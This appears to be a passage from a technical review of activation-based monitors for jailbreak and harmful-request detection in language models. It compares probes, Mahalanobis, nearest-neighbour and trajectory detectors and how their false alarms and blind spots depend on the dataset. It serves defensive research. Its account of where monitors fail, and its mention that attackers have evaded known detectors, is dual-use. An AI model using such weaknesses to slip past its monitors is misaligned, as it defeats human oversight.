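Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they look a lot like defensive security work and somewhat like ordinary programming. The best probes classified prompts about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro did when asked to, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

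The main difficulty was long prompts. Training on them takes far more computing infrastructure, so the team trained on short prompts and tested on long ones, where the usual probe designs did badly. Suppose a 2,000-token prompt contains 20 harmful tokens in a row that score 10 each, and the rest score −1. The average is −0.89, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt would miss them. One of the new designs takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, which here is 10. Another, MultiMax, uses several sets of weights and adds up the highest token score from each.

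The basic probe formula uses raw activations, so an activation's length can affect the score. The newer designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, so the score need not change in proportion to length. Taking a maximum over activations may also make unusual lengths matter more, because a single long activation can set the score for the whole prompt.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a monitor for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads the prompt and the model's reply, and estimates at each token the probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe formula does not normalize the length of the activation vectors. During training, the team averaged the scores over a sliding window of tokens, because a single token with a spuriously high activation could otherwise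 flag an entire exchange.

The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model trained as a classifier. The two seem to pick up partly different signals, since they did better together than either did alone. The system used less than one-fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

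The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Even if every flag was wrong, the false positive rate was about 0.05%, or 500 false alarms per million exchanges.

### Distance from benign prompts

Unlike a probe, a Mahalanobis monitor can work without labelled harmful examples. It uses the same kind of distance as the image detectors, but measures it from the average benign activation. Suppose that average is (10, 0), and benign activations have a standard deviation of 2 in the first entry and 0.5 in the second, with no correlation between the entries. Measured in standard deviations, the activation (14, 0) is at distance 2 and (10, 2) is at distance 4. The second activation has a norm of 10.2, which is closer to the average activation's norm of 10 than the first's 14. It is still farther away by Mahalanobis distance because it differs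 from the average in an entry where benign activations vary little.

Length still affects the distance. The activation (20, 0) points in the same direction as the average but is still at distance 5. In *Mahalanobis++*, scaling activations to the same length before computing the distance improved detection on most image models.

Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, tested a monitor on LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text. They fitted the monitor to normalised activations at a middle layer, using 414 benign examples and no jailbreaks, and it separated three sets of jailbreaks from benign inputs with an AUROC of 0.994. But the benign test inputs came from the same dataset as the 414 examples, so the test included no unfamiliar harmless inputs.

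They then tested JailDAM, an earlier benign-only detector, with added harmless datasets that it was not trained on, such as questions about medical images. Its AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706 and its precision from 95% to 57%, though it still caught about 95% of the attacks. A monitor trained on only one kind of benign input tends to flag every other kind as an attack.

#### Adding a malicious reference group

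Hua and colleagues score a prompt by subtracting its distance to the nearest malicious group from its distance to the nearest benign group. A medical question might be 8 from the benign group and 12 from the malicious one, for a score of −4. A jailbreak might also be 8 from the benign group but only 3 from the malicious one, for a score of 5. A monitor that measured only the distance to benign groups would give both prompts the same score.

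The contrast also helps other detectors. Giving JailDAM a second component trained on malicious inputs raised its AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915 on a more varied benchmark. But this means collecting attacks again, and they have to resemble the attacks that come later. Hua and colleagues' detectors worked on one type of attack held out of training, but failed on attacks spread over several messages until the training data included five to ten examples of them.

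Their full method, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), works as follows:

1. Find the layers where benign and malicious prompts are furthest apart, using pairs of prompts with almost identical wording.
2. Take the activation of the prompt's last token at one of these layers, which turn out to be in the middle of the model.
3. Compress its roughly 4,000 numbers to 256 with a small trained network, and scale the result to unit length.
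4. Compare the distances to the benign and malicious groups, using either the Mahalanobis distance or the distance to the 50th-nearest example.

The scaling comes after the compression, and the network is nonlinear, so the length of its input can change the direction of its output. Some information about the original norm may therefore remain after scaling.

#### Counting neighbours

SALLIE, the detector that Azov and colleagues compared with perplexity filters, stores the last-token activations of about 65,000 labelled examples, both text and images, and uses no trained network. For a new prompt, it finds the most similar stored activations at each of several layers and counts how many come from malicious examples. If four of the five nearest are malicious at one layer and two of five at another, the average score is 0.6.

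SALLIE measures similarity by cosine, which ignores length. However, its best text settings on all three models first compress the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), and standard PCA starts by subtracting the average activation, which makes the original length affect the cosine. For example, the activations (9, 3) and (18, 6) point the same way, but subtracting an average of (10, 0) turns them into (−1, 3) and (8, 6), which point in different directions.

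Azov and colleagues also ran the nearest-neighbour version of RCS on their own data, choosing every threshold to allow at most 0.1% false alarms on validation prompts. On the Phi-3.5 model, RCS missed 17% of text jailbreaks and almost no text injections, but flagged 32% of benign text. SALLIE flagged only 0.5% of benign text, but missed 39% of the jailbreaks and 32% of the injections. Neither result is close to the AUROC of 0.977 that Hua and colleagues reported for RCS on LLaVA, and it isn't clear from the false alarm rates which method is better.

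### Watching the reply, or looking inside a block

The monitors from Hua and Azov and their colleagues act before the model replies. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often too early. They built reference groups from 8,000 benign and 10,000 plainly harmful instructions, and found that the activations of jailbreak prompts lay between the two groups and overlapped the benign one. As the model wrote its answer, its activations moved towards the harmful group.

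TrajGuard therefore measures each new token's Mahalanobis distance to both groups at eight layers. It averages the difference over recent tokens and raises an alert when the resulting score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row. Raising the alert took 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks. The protected model then checks whether its own partial answer is harmful. Without this second check, the false positive rate on harmless test prompts rose by 18.4 percentage points.

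None of TrajGuard's formulas divides an activation by its norm, so the norm can affect its results. The drift towards the harmful group could in principle include a change in norm, but Liu and colleagues don't separate norm from direction.

In *Alert*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) also train without jailbreaks, using only benign and plainly harmful prompts, but they claim to detect jailbreaks from the prompt alone. The fourth layer's feed-forward block multiplies two vectors together, which they call gating and context features. They train one classifier on each vector and average the predictions.

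The detector's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of vector. With ordinary activations at the same layer, it caught no jailbreaks from AutoDAN, which fits TrajGuard's finding that jailbreak prompts look benign. Using the gating and context features raised its accuracy from 49% to 94%, and weighting the tokens raised it to 98%.

The weights depend on how far each token's features are from the average features of benign and harmful prompts. For distances of 10 and 12, a softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the odd tokens in the text around a jailbreak's request get little weight. The distances are Euclidean, so they depend on the lengths of the feature vectors, but not on the length of the residual stream, because the block's input is a normalised copy of it.

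The table compares the four methods. "Caught" is the share of attacks detected, and XSTest is a set of questions that sound dangerous, though many are harmless.

| Detector | Detection | False alarms | Cost | Can activation length enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCS, Mahalanobis, on LLaVA | AUROC 0.986; 97% caught | 15% | 5.5% on top of reading the prompt | Through the compression network |
| RCS, nearest neighbour, on LLaVA | AUROC 0.977; 94% caught | 10% | 4.0% on top of reading the prompt | Through the compression network |
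| SALLIE, text, on Phi-3.5 | 61% of jailbreaks and 68% of injections caught | 0.5% | 0.7 seconds for 1,000 tokens, including the model's own pass | Through PCA |
| TrajGuard on Vicuna 7B | Successful attacks fall from 75% to 5% | 1.5 points more on XSTest | 5.2 milliseconds per generated token | Yes |
| Alert on Llama 3 8B | 96% accuracy | Included in accuracy | One pass and two small classifiers | Only the lengths of features inside the block |

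The test sets differ too much to rank these methods. None of the methods relies on the activation norm alone, and none of the papers measures how much the norm contributes.

### When a detector recognises the dataset

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed tested what probes actually separate. They trained two linear probes on Vicuna 7B to detect harmful prompts, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. Their first comparison used harmful and benign prompts from JailbreakBench, which pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar subject. The second used two collections of harmless prompts.

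| Comparison | Early-layer probe | Middle-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and benign prompts from one benchmark (AUROC) | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| Two harmless datasets (AUROC) | 0.866 | 0.792 |
| Plain harmful prompts blocked | 21% | 89% |

A pure harm detector should score about 0.5 when separating two harmless datasets, because neither contains harm to detect. The early-layer probe scored 0.866, much higher than its 0.643 on actual harm, and Alotaibi and Ahmed call it substantially a topic detector. The middle-layer probe did detect harm, but it also scored 0.792 on the harmless datasets, so it responded strongly to where a prompt came from as well.

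This makes near-perfect results elsewhere suspect. Most jailbreak studies take their attacks and benign prompts from different datasets, so a probe can do well by detecting each dataset's topics, formats or typical openings rather than harm. *TERM* (2026), which compares six monitoring signals, is unusually clear that its positive labels mean the prompt came from a jailbreak dataset, not that the model's answer was unsafe.

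*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports an AUROC of exactly 1.0 on three benchmarks, using logistic regression on the average of a prompt's token embeddings. The embeddings came from a small model with no safety training. This average ignores word order and context, so the classifier can use only information about which tokens a prompt contains. Thapliyal concludes that harmful intent is already linearly separable in the embeddings. I think differences in vocabulary between the datasets are at least as likely to explain the result, although 50 of the 80 benign prompts were deliberately difficult questions on subjects such as security and chemistry.

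The training and test data may also have overlapped, because Thapliyal's main detector trained on 100 JailbreakBench requests and the benchmark has only 100 harmful behaviours. Such an overlap wouldn't explain the perfect scores on the other two benchmarks.

The same doubt applies to detectors with more careful tests. The classifier from Kadali and Papalexakis worked even in base models, so it can't have depended on a conflict between the jailbreak and safety training. Alert, from Lin and colleagues, partly avoids the problem because it wasn't trained on the jailbreaks it was tested on, so it can't have memorised their templates. But the test sets contained no harmless requests in the same templates, and Alert might flag those too. It also reads an early layer, and its accuracy for AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna was 91% on AdvBench but only 68% on XSTest.

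#### Thresholds move with the dataset

Alotaibi and Ahmed set both thresholds to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. In testing, the middle-layer probe blocked 1.8% of that collection, but 26% of JailbreakBench's benign prompts and 15% of another set of harmless prompts that models often refuse. The early-layer probe blocked 1.3%, 7% and 1%, respectively.

The rate of missed attacks can be just as uneven. SALLIE, run on Gemma-3, caught 99% of the attacks in one collection of instructions hidden in images and missed all 140 in another, so an average over the two would be misleading.

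False alarms also add up when a service combines monitors. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the two probes together with five other safeguards, and the combination left 83% of JailbreakBench's benign prompts unanswered, while the unprotected model refused 8%. Adding a norm score to such a set would be worthwhile only if it detected attacks that the others missed, because its false alarms would add more refusals.

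#### Why norms are open to the same error

A norm score isn't trained, so it can't learn to recognise a dataset. But features such as length and line breaks affect norms, and these can differ between two collections of harmless prompts. If one collection happens to have the same format as a set of jailbreaks, it will get the same scores as the jailbreaks.

A norm score is also harder to fix than a probe. If a probe confuses medical questions with attacks, its developers can add medical questions to the benign training data, and retraining may produce a direction that separates the two. With a single averaged norm, developers can adjust only the threshold. If medical questions and attacks have the same norms, any threshold will either pass both or flag both.

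Alotaibi and Ahmed's second comparison would be easy to repeat in any norm study. Suppose a norm score separates jailbreaks from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.85. This is weak evidence of jailbreak detection if the score also separates pairs of harmless datasets with AUROCs around 0.83, but much more convincing if those AUROCs are about 0.55. An AUROC of 0.17 should count the same as 0.83, because either one means that the datasets have clearly different norms.

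### Testing many prompts at once

Attackers have evaded activation-based detectors they knew about, and one proposed response is to examine many prompts together. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) compares the activations of a batch of incoming prompts with those of an attack-free reference batch, using a test that checks whether the two could plausibly have come from the same source. The method needs no examples of attacks and reports which features of the activations differ.

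On a set of jailbreaks for Llama 3, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also showed that the jailbreaks formed two groups in nearly perpendicular directions, one of direct requests and one of requests inside a scaffold of other text. A probe could therefore miss one of the groups. For example, if one group lies along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1), a probe with weights (1, 0) gives every prompt in the second group a score of zero, while a probe with weights (1, 1) responds to both. The same two groups also appeared in benign prompts, so the split at least partly reflects how people write prompts.

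Averaging over a large batch of prompts could make even a weak norm score useful. In an earlier example, jailbreaks had norms 2% higher on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, so the AUROC for single prompts was only 0.56. If 5% of a batch are jailbreaks, the batch's average norm rises by 0.1%. In a batch of 10,000 prompts, chance alone moves the average by about 0.1%, which would hide the rise. In a batch of a million, chance moves it by only 0.01%, a tenth of the rise from jailbreaks.

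The dataset problem is worst here, though, because a two-sample test is designed to detect differences between datasets. A school holiday or a new group of users could easily change the average norm by 0.1% without any attacks. A larger batch reduces random variation but not these changes, and the alarm doesn't identify which prompts to block. A service would need reference batches from many ordinary days to learn how much its benign traffic varies, and a separate monitor to find the attacks within a suspicious batch.
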